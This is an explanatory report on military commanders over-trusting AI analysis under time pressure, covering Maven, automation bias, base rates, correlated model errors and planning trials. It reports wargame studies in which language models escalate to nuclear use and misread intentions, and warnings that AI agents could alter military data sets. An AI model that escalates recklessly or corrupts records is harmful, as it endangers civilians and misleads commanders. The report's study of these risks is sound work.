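# Over-trust in AI analysis by military leaders under time pressure

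## What is the risk, and who is exposed to it?

Over-trust is the danger that military leaders rely on AI analysis more than they should, above all when they have minutes to decide and do not know how the software produced it. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft the assessments on which commanders act. These decision-support systems analyse data and offer findings or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets.

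In a hypothetical case, it is two in the morning and a division commander receives a one-page assessment that identifies eleven trucks on a road as rocket artillery heading to firing positions. In ten minutes the trucks will enter a town, where a strike would endanger residents. Her staff produced the page with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It cites drone video and two intercepted messages and ends with "high confidence". The two messages are actually one message that was entered in the database twice, but she has no way to see that. She may destroy a relief convoy if she approves the strike, or lose soldiers to the rockets if she doesn't.

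### From sensor to order

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six functions of a decision-support system. Such a system takes in and organises data, generates information for each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares its store of knowledge, and exchanges data directly with other military systems.

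In a targeting cell, these functions form a sequence. The software collects drone video, radar tracks, intercepts and the positions of friendly units. It combines reports that seem to concern the same object, ranks the objects by threat or priority, recommends a unit to strike each one, and drafts the report or order. After a human approves, Maven automatically sends the target data and fire orders to artillery units. The output depends on the user. A tactical air defender gets a list of airborne threats and the units that could intercept them, while a combatant commander, who is responsible for a whole region or function, gets unusual patterns in an adversary's behaviour and an estimate of the risk.

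*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes workflows in which AI determines which options reach a commander. Even if she rejects the recommended strike, she is still choosing among options the AI selected, and she may never see an object that the software ranked low.

Other people also handle the software's output before it reaches the commander. The analyst picks the data, writes the question and decides whether the answer is worth reporting. The staff officer condenses it and fits it into a plan. The legal adviser judges whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, using facts that others supply. Each of them usually sees less of the raw material than the one before, and caveats get dropped, so "probably a launcher, partly obscured" becomes "launcher". Provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it, also becomes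 less complete. An analyst can hide it without meaning to. The Moderate Voice's *A False AI Report Nearly Started a War With China* relays CNN reporting of one such case, in which an analyst relied on a chatbot's misreading of a Chinese ship's cargo and then used the chatbot to write up the finding as a standard report. Four people may see a finding on its way up without anyone attempting independent verification, which means checking it against evidence that did not pass through the same system.

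The officers who approve strikes are only part of the exposed group. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command held licences by early 2026. General-purpose tools have spread faster. Siegel's *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI “Data Minutes” for Multi-Domain Missions* quotes the Pentagon's chief technology officer as saying that the number of AI users rose by about 1,420,000 in a year, or 1,775 percent. That implies there were only about 80,000 at the start, so most users must be fairly new to the tools. The two kinds of software have also been combined. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

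The merger of chatbots and image classifiers matters because the two go wrong in different ways. A classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, often with a score. Testers can run it on thousands of pictures whose content they know and count the misses and false alarms. The results hold only for similar pictures. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily perform well in Germany or Russia. A language model accepts almost any question and composes an answer, so its error rate on one task is a poor guide to its error rate on another. It can also state falsehoods fluently and support them with invented reasons that fit what the user expects, whereas a classifier's wrong label comes with no argument for it. Probasco and colleagues are particularly wary of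 products that vendors present as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because operators with a conversational interface may be tempted to hand over tasks that nobody has tested.

### Too much trust, too little, and control

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, adds that it can persist despite contradictory evidence. In Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know*, the Army research psychologist Michael Hay describes two kinds of error it causes. An error of commission is acting on a system's wrong advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning. In the case of the trucks, a leader could make the first error if the software flags a relief convoy, or the second if it overlooks a rocket unit.

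Algorithm aversion, the opposite of over-trust, is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative. Defense One (2026) cites researchers who describe it as premature distrust that also raises the risk of accidents. A military that trained its officers only to doubt AI would therefore replace over-trust with algorithm aversion.

Leaders should instead have calibrated trust, which means relying on a system more or less depending on how accurate it is at the task at hand. For example, a system might identify rocket launchers correctly 95 times in 100 in open desert but 60 times in 100 in a town at dusk. An officer who trusts it moderately in both places will waste time on the desert findings and accept too many of the urban ones. Calibrated trust can even mean not intervening at all. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who do not touch the control stick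 during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. They monitor the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft. But a catapult launch is a narrow task that the Navy has repeated many times, unlike an assessment of eleven trucks at night.

Appropriate control is a leader's real ability to judge, change or stop an action, and it requires information, time, competence and authority. The commander in the invented case has full authority and perhaps the competence, but she lacks the information, and ten minutes may not be enough to get it. This is why Kahn thinks the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, and why US policy speaks of appropriate levels of human judgment. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that people picture someone in the loop like Stanislav Petrov,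 the Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to report an apparent American missile launch and was right. Petrov was useful because he could disbelieve the machine, and putting another person in the same role does not give them that ability.

### The risk in four links

The concern is really a chain of four claims, and each can fail or hold separately.

1. The output is unfit for the decision. It may be false, or it may be good enough for another purpose, as a summary can orient a staff and still be too thin to justify a strike. This link breaks where testers have tried the system on the same task in similar conditions and found it reliable.
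2. The leader cannot tell. The link breaks if the product shows its sources and their age, or if someone in the room knows what to ask.
3. Time prevents checking. Some deadlines come from the enemy and some from the headquarters itself. Probasco and colleagues warn that once an organisation assumes AI makes decisions faster and cheaper, it presses commanders to "do more with less". A check prepared in advance, or permission to wait, breaks the link.
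4. Repetition makes acceptance the norm. If the system is usually right, most unchecked approvals turn out well and checking begins to look like a waste of effort. Units can break the link by auditing past outputs and keeping their own analytic skills in use.

If checks always work, the share of all outputs that a leader wrongly accepts is *u* × *m* × *t*, where *u* is the share of outputs that are unfit, *m* is the share of unfit outputs that the leader fails to recognise, and *t* is the share of those unrecognised outputs that nobody checks. With invented values of 10, 50 and 60 percent, that is 3 in 100. If habit then leads leaders to miss 90 percent of the unfit outputs and their staffs to leave 90 percent of those unchecked, the share rises to about 8 in 100 with the same software. If any one of the three falls to zero, the product is zero, so a headquarters need not solve every problem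 at once.

### What a commander has to know

A commander needs much the same kind of knowledge about an AI system that she already needs about a weapon or an informant. Probasco and colleagues name three areas: whether the system's scope is well defined, whether its data support its conclusions, and how the operator and the machine perform together. None of this requires her to build models or follow the mathematics inside them.

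For the trucks, the questions would be roughly these. Did anyone test this tool on moving vehicles at night, and how often was it wrong? How old is the video? Do the two messages come from two sources? What would the page look like if these were aid trucks? Asking the third question would have exposed the duplicate message, and staff with access to the original messages could answer it in a minute or two.

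She also has to interpret probabilities correctly. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that gives a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one that reports that, in 90 percent of past cases with certain indicators, unrest followed within a stated number of weeks. The second wording prompts a reader to ask how many cases there were and whether they resembled the current one, while the first sounds like a fact about the future. Some uncertainty will remain whatever the data, because an enemy's next move depends on choices the enemy hasn't made yet.

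It is hard to say how many leaders have this knowledge. In a Business Insider interview, reported in Ukrainian by UNIAN in *Це не соус для салату*, a US Army major compared the common attitude to AI with the American fondness for ranch dressing. He said people don't know what is in the dressing or how it is made, but expect it to improve whatever they pour it on. He added that his own division was more methodical.

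### Who raises the concern, and who doubts it

Hay worries about incentives as much as ignorance. A commander who trusts her own judgment and errs may look reckless, while one who followed the system can plead that she used the most advanced tool available. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, fear that deference to AI will gradually erode the intuition commanders build through practice. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, points to stress and organisational pressure as well as fabricated outputs and misclassification. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace human authentication. These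 arguments rest mostly on plausibility, and Hay concedes that nobody yet knows how automation bias will appear in Army units under the stress of combat.

Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has also urged caution. In May 2026 he called for a "reality check" on combat AI at a special operations conference in Tampa, according to Breaking Defense's *'Have to be very careful'* (2026). AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but only if humans were confident that it would deliver violence where they intended. In Task & Purpose, he compared this to the first stone from the first sling, whose thrower had to trust where it would land. The comparison fits a weapon better than an assessment, because a slinger sees the stone fall, whereas a commander who strikes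 the wrong convoy may not learn of it for weeks. Bradley's senior enlisted adviser and his acquisition chief spoke of AI mainly as relief from administrative and mundane work, but a Pentagon official told AP anonymously that the aim was to help troops identify and strike targets faster. Also in May, Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers, according to Military Times' *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making* (2026). This was a politician's advice, not evidence of how officers behave.

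Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, told AP that the public tends to underestimate how cautiously the US military treats new technology. Commanders want their missions to succeed, and hitting the wrong target is a failure by their own standards.

There is also a serious case that commanders need AI's help. Staffs without modern AI made terrible mistakes, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on the Kunduz hospital in 2015. Software does not tire, and it can go through more material than any staff. With Maven, 20 soldiers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* recounts that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2021 that AI could reduce civilian deaths.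 He cited an analysis in which misidentification accounted for about half of the US-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan.

I find the staffing figure less decisive than its admirers do, since it measures labour and leaves open how often the 20 were right.

Work's argument is stronger, but it depends on software identifying people and vehicles better than soldiers do in combat. A tired commander has the most to gain from good analysis but, according to Hay, is also the most inclined to accept a quick, confident answer without questioning it.

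The most direct challenge to this concern comes from an experiment. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which researchers rebuilt a targeting decision-support system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers had expected critics to predict automation bias, but they found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion. Officers may well hesitate when they face an explicit recommendation to kill and can see the likely civilian harm. The commander with the eleven trucks faces a different problem, because the error is in the evidence she uses to judge whether a strike would harm any civilians.

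## When is AI analysis unfit for a military decision?

AI analysis is unfit for a decision that requires something more accurate, detailed or up-to-date. A commander therefore can't approve a product once and rely on it for every decision, and she needs to know how it tends to fail. Many failures start in the input data.

### Old data, unfamiliar conditions and deception

A decision-support system works from records that go out of date. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, an intelligence official describes a shared picture that draws on dozens or even thousands of data sources and updates every 15 minutes. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels ten kilometres between updates. If the map shows the truck without the time of the last sighting, the commander will mistake an old position for a current one. Records of buildings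 also go out of date, though over longer periods. A barracks that has become a clinic stays listed as a barracks until someone edits the entry.

Missing data is harder to notice. An empty patch on the map can mean that no enemy is there or that no sensor covered the area. Probasco and colleagues note that data on friendly forces is also incomplete, since units with poor communications may not report their positions accurately, and that a single sensor can flood the system with reports from one area. Software that ranks areas by the number of detections will then rank that area above a more dangerous one with less sensor coverage. Commanders can't wait for complete data, either. Probasco and colleagues cite Colin Powell's rule that a commander needs at least 40 percent of the information to decide, and risks deciding too late if she waits for more than 70 percent.

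AI analysis can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. To train an image classifier, developers show it labelled pictures while a program adjusts its internal weights until it produces the right labels. The adjustment can exploit any pattern that helps. If most of the launchers in the pictures stood on sand, the classifier may respond to sand as well as to launchers, and it may miss the same launchers on wet farmland. The screen may show no sign that anything has changed. Probasco and colleagues describe a civilian example in which models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Habits change faster in war, and an enemy changes some of them on purpose.

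An enemy who knows what the software responds to can fake it. A wooden launcher with a heater inside gives a classifier the shape and warmth of a real one. AI has also made it easy to forge voices, faces and documents. Adm. Frank Bradley of US Special Operations Command told a symposium in Honolulu that his own staff had played tricks on him with AI, and that outsiders probably couldn't have spotted the fakes. He also warned that AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, could attack the data sets that US forces use. If an agent altered an original record, even a careful analyst who went back to that record would confirm the false information.

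Deception can do harm even when nobody believes it. A US counterintelligence official told Defense One that every source will become increasingly suspect, and a staff that distrusts its sources may dismiss a true warning. Both officials were warning of a risk, though, and neither described a forgery that had misled a commander in an operation.

### Why most alerts can be false

Many systems attach a confidence score to each finding. The score is calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the findings that score 90 percent turn out to be right. Classifier scores often aren't calibrated. A typical classifier divides its score among the labels it has, so a vehicle of a type missing from the training pictures still gets one of those labels, sometimes with a high score. A language model's "high confidence" is even weaker evidence, because the model produces those words the same way it produces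 the rest of its text, and they may not be based on any record of how often it was right.

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that one catches 95 percent of rocket launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of other vehicles, and that 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher. Out of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are launchers and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. That makes 590 alerts, of which 95 are right, or about 16 percent. In probabilities:

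P(launcher | alert) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16

The result is low because of the base rate, the share of launchers among all the vehicles that the detector examines. A vendor who tests the same detector on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles can honestly report that 95 percent of its alerts are right. If the detector is used on a wood chosen from other intelligence, where one vehicle in five is a launcher, about 83 percent of its alerts will be right. The software is identical in all these cases, so a commander who knows only its accuracy can't judge how far to believe an alert.

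The detector on the road is still useful for deciding where to look next, because it cuts the search from 10,000 vehicles to 590 and misses only five launchers. It is unfit for approving a strike on any one of those 590 vehicles.

### Three reports from one source

The natural response to a doubtful alert is to ask for another report, which helps if the reports are independent. Before any alert, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. The detector flags 95 percent of launchers and 5 percent of other vehicles, so one alert multiplies the odds by 19, to 19 to 99, which is the 16 percent probability given above. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent errors also flags the vehicle, the odds are multiplied by 19 again and the probability rises to 78 percent. A third such alert raises it to 99 percent. If all three alerts come from one picture, the probability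 stays at 16 percent.

Staffs can turn one report into several apparent sources without noticing. For example, a drone operator types "possible launcher". A program puts a symbol on the map, a language model mentions the launcher in the nightly summary, and the neighbouring unit's software uses that summary in its own estimate. The commander now has a map, a summary and an estimate from another headquarters that all agree. Their agreement is not further evidence of a launcher, because all three depend on the operator's report and would also agree if the operator had mistaken a crane for one.

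Intelligence services made this kind of mistake long before language models. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, a key part of the US case that Iraq had biological weapons rested on one informant, code-named Curveball, whose credibility was already in serious doubt. The WMD Commission, set up by the president to explain the failure, reported that investigators found no stockpiles of biological agents and no mobile factories for making them. AI can turn one observation into several differently worded documents within minutes, so a reader can no longer recognise their common origin by the phrasing.

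Asking a second AI model is a poor substitute for a second source, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from competing companies. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

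Taking a majority vote among several models doesn't make the answer reliable either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98 percent.

None of these studies used military material, so the exact figures won't carry over to a targeting cell. But if a second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms instead of 5 percent, its agreement would raise the probability of a launcher from 16 percent to only about 27 percent. A different kind of evidence, such as a patrol that can see the vehicle, would be far more useful.

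### What language models invent, omit and harden

A language model builds its answer by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the text so far, and a likely continuation can be false. If an officer asks who commands an enemy battalion and no document names the commander, the most likely continuation may still be a plausible name and rank.

In planning work, AI models may now leave out important information more often than they invent it, though invention is their better-known fault. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff reads everything it has and states the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of them. About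 60 percent of the failures to include something required were plain omissions and fewer than 2 percent were wrong or unsupported statements, with 28 percent unclassified. Omissions are harder for a commander to catch than strange statements, because the brief contains nothing about the missing risk for her to query.

The models also presented doubtful reports as facts. This is typical of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance for the part of the brief that sets out what the staff knows. The models made such mistakes there in 44 percent of the possible cases.

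A finished brief can lose provenance. A raw report states its source, time and uncertainties, but a model that combines ten reports into one paragraph can drop any of these without making the paragraph read worse. In one case, the source packet listed seven partner governments in a table. The brief cited the table three times but called the governments only "willing regional partners". An officer who had to request overflight rights that night would need the packet, which she might no longer have, to find out which governments to ask.

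The test has weaknesses. Another language model graded the briefs, and it agreed with four military planners only moderately, about as well as they agreed with one another. A limit of 3,000 words caused some of the omissions, and scores rose when the researchers removed it. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, a company that sells AI software to the US military, although the results are not favorable to the industry. The largest weakness is that no human staff wrote briefs for comparison, because one brief can take a planning team a week or more. Tired staff working overnight might well omit more than the models did.

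### Questions they answer well and badly

Software is most dependable when the answer already exists and someone can check it. For example, it can look for a known type of ship in a harbour, or for every report that mentions a certain bridge. It can calculate which streets a sniper could see from a given roof. It is similarly dependable for predictions based on physics, such as where a missile will land.

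AI analysis does much worse at judging an enemy's intentions than at assessing things that can be observed directly. Rare events are also difficult to predict because there are too few examples to learn from. Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most hundreds of recorded uprisings, while weather models learn from vastly more examples and still give reliable forecasts only about a week ahead. A program that predicted no uprising every week would be right nearly all the time but useless for warning of one.

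The effects of an action are even harder to predict, because records show what happened after past strikes but not what would have happened without them. Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few tactical or operational models that aren't based on physics have ever been adequately validated. CSET argues that when data on war is this scarce, traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable than AI, because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the context.

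*MA-Bench* shows the same decline within a single task. The models met 58 percent of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 percent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when they had to infer a judgment that no document contained. They were especially weak at identifying what the commander still needed to find out. Readers can't see these differences in a chat window, because all the answers are written in the same confident prose.

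### Trials of AI planning

Planning combines both kinds of question. Matching aircraft to targets, fuel and time is largely calculation, and AI has begun to outdo human staffs at it. The US Air Force tested this in 2025 in three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Human teams and software from several companies had to produce courses of action, outline plans for a commander to choose from.

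In the second experiment, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and blamed them on the developers' two-week deadline. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is more favourable and rates the software as accurate as the humans. It also reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Even at 90 percent, 6,000 solutions would include 600 invalid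 ones for the staff to find.

AI outperformed humans most clearly in the third experiment. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour for problems that included protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the humans' plans. The humans took about 19 minutes. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that the tools took less than a minute and that the team observed no invented statements.

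Col. John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the humans under stress and outside their normal training, and one of them was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had cleaned up all the data and adapted the briefing documents to its software beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

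The stress seems a weak objection, since real staffs also face unfamiliar problems when they are tired and short of time. Data preparation is a more serious concern. In a war, somebody would have to redo it whenever the situation changed, and any error in it would affect every plan. Another weakness is that the simulation in the third experiment could not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in the second, so people added its effects by hand. The 97 percent is good evidence that software can handle a well-defined planning problem better than a hurried staff, but it is much weaker evidence about a problem whose main uncertainty is how the enemy will respond.

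### Wargames and unstable advice

Language models have done worse in wargames, where that uncertainty is central. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment in which five models each controlled eight fictional nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted it.

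In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model made a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used these weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

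The games also show that models can badly misread intentions. In one game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's restraint was a sign of weakening resolve, and GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Human leaders have made similar misjudgments, and Payne had no human players for comparison. But he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

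Models look less escalatory when they answer single questions, but their answers are inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions of escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

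The instability arises because these models usually pick each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, and one different word near the start can lead to a different conclusion. The wording of the prompt can also change the answer. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the share of nuclear answers rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Similarly, a shadow or a strip of tape that a person would ignore can change the label an image classifier assigns.

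Changing the country had a larger effect. On average across the eight models, 31 percent of answers were nuclear when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may be sound strategy, because states have different nuclear doctrines. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes another test in which models acted most aggressively as the United States, so a finding about one set of models and questions may not hold for another.

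A staff can run the same question five times in a minute or two, and if the answers differ, that is a good reason to set the advice aside. Matching answers are a weaker reason to trust it. For example, Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

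## Why do people accept wrong machine advice, and what does time pressure change?

Asking an AI the same question five times takes a minute or two, but people often skip checks that would take them seconds. In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist told them to shut down the wrong engine, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 percent of the pilots using the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those using a traditional checklist.

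Those pilots acted on wrong advice, which is an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to notice. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot flying on autopilot who doesn't correct a drift in altitude, even though the altimeter shows it, because no alarm sounds. Similarly, an officer in a headquarters can miss a rocket unit that the software never flagged, because she will find it only if she looks for it herself.

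### How wrong advice gets accepted

Mosier and another psychologist, Linda Skitka, attributed these errors to people trying to save effort. People normally gather evidence, compare it and then judge. When a machine supplies an answer, they use it in place of this work, as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In a study that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, participants knew that the automated aid was very reliable but imperfect and that the other instruments were completely reliable. Some still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Believing that computers make better decisions was only weakly related to these errors, so people can accept wrong advice without holding that belief.

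In a later experiment, 120 final-year medical students showed the same habit when they prescribed drugs using simulated software that sometimes gave wrong advice. In the simpler cases, wrong advice increased errors of omission by 33.3 percent and errors of commission by 65.8 percent compared with having no software, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the software's mistake.

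Other researchers put more weight on trust. In one experiment, 84 students read identical advice and rated it as more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer. In another, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, but their trust in it rose once someone explained why it might err. Both explanations can apply to the same officer, but they require different remedies. Showing her the system's error rate may correct excessive trust, but it won't help much if she has stopped checking other information.

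People also monitor a system less closely when it seems to be working, and this starts before any particular decision. An officer who has barely glanced at the drone feed for three hours won't know what normal traffic on the road looks like, so a wrong label won't seem odd to her.

The first answer also affects how people read the evidence they do check. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, attribute part of the problem to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial reference point. If the eleven trucks are labelled on the page as rocket artillery, an analyst who then opens the video is likely to ask whether the shapes could be launchers. They could be, but they could also be aid trucks. Amoroso and colleagues also cite a related habit described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People build the best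 story they can from the information they have and treat missing information as if it didn't exist. The list of targets is already on the screen, but someone has to look for the reasons against each one.

Finally, people may feel less responsible when a machine shares the decision. Each person who handles a finding can assume that someone else has checked it. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, measured this in 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators and rated their responsibility for each decision on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75 without AI advice and 69 with it, a small drop that still left them feeling largely responsible. But Skitka's work suggests that what people have to answer for affects how well they check. Her participants made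 fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but making them accountable for a tracking task didn't help.

### Why a reliable system's errors are hard to catch

As an invented example, suppose a system produces 1,000 findings and 100 are wrong. The officer who reviews them sees about one error in every ten findings, so she stays alert and catches 70, which leaves 30. A better system gets only 10 wrong. She now sees one error in every 100 findings, has little idea what one looks like, and catches only one of the 10. The better system is still safer, because she accepts 9 errors instead of 30, but her review now removes 10 percent of the errors instead of 70 percent, so a force can no longer count it as much of a safeguard.

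Feedback can help keep reviewers alert. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and give the obvious wrong answer to others.

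In the first of three experiments, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71 percent when its answer was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. When they consulted it and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent for the others.

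That is a large improvement, but people still accepted most of the wrong advice, even in conditions far better than a headquarters can offer. A targeting officer doesn't learn within seconds whether each approval was correct, and for some strikes she never finds out.

### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people become more careful when lives are at stake, using a simulated drone mission and a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. They didn't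 know that the robot's opinion was random.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 percent in the second (423 people). Accuracy fell from 72 percent before the robot spoke to 54 percent after it disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. Participants were not rushed and had committed to an answer before hearing the advice, so forming a judgment first was not enough to protect them from bad advice.

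The participants did not simply obey the robot. They changed their minds less often when they had been confident, and they were more reluctant to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been better, switching would often have been sensible. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence. The robot had told them that it was fallible, and they never learned whether its advice was right.

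Holbrook and colleagues used university participants and an online sample, and they say the task doesn't resemble real military target identification. These differences may help to explain why the 2,015 Israeli military personnel in the experiment described earlier, unlike those participants, often rejected a targeting system's advice. Military personnel weighing a strike can draw on training, rules and the likely harm to civilians when they judge a machine's advice, while people with only a fading memory of an image have little basis for questioning it.

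*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, also found resistance. Participants often questioned the AI's moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following its advice blindly. However, these are self-reports, and anyone who had followed the advice without noticing couldn't have reported it.

### What a deadline changes

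Experimental results are mixed on whether a shorter deadline makes people rely more on a machine. They show more consistently that people make worse decisions under time pressure.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, ran two experiments in which people searched X-ray images of luggage, alone or with an aid of higher or lower reliability. They had 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. As Salatino and colleagues summarise the results, time pressure affected performance with or without an aid, and participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. But people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so overall they lost more than they gained by departing from its advice. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment.

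In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer of the system's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. Rice and Keller reported a more favourable effect in 2009. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more often and did as well or better. Relying on the aid more helped in that case because its advice was good, though the later paper's title describes the benefits as limited.

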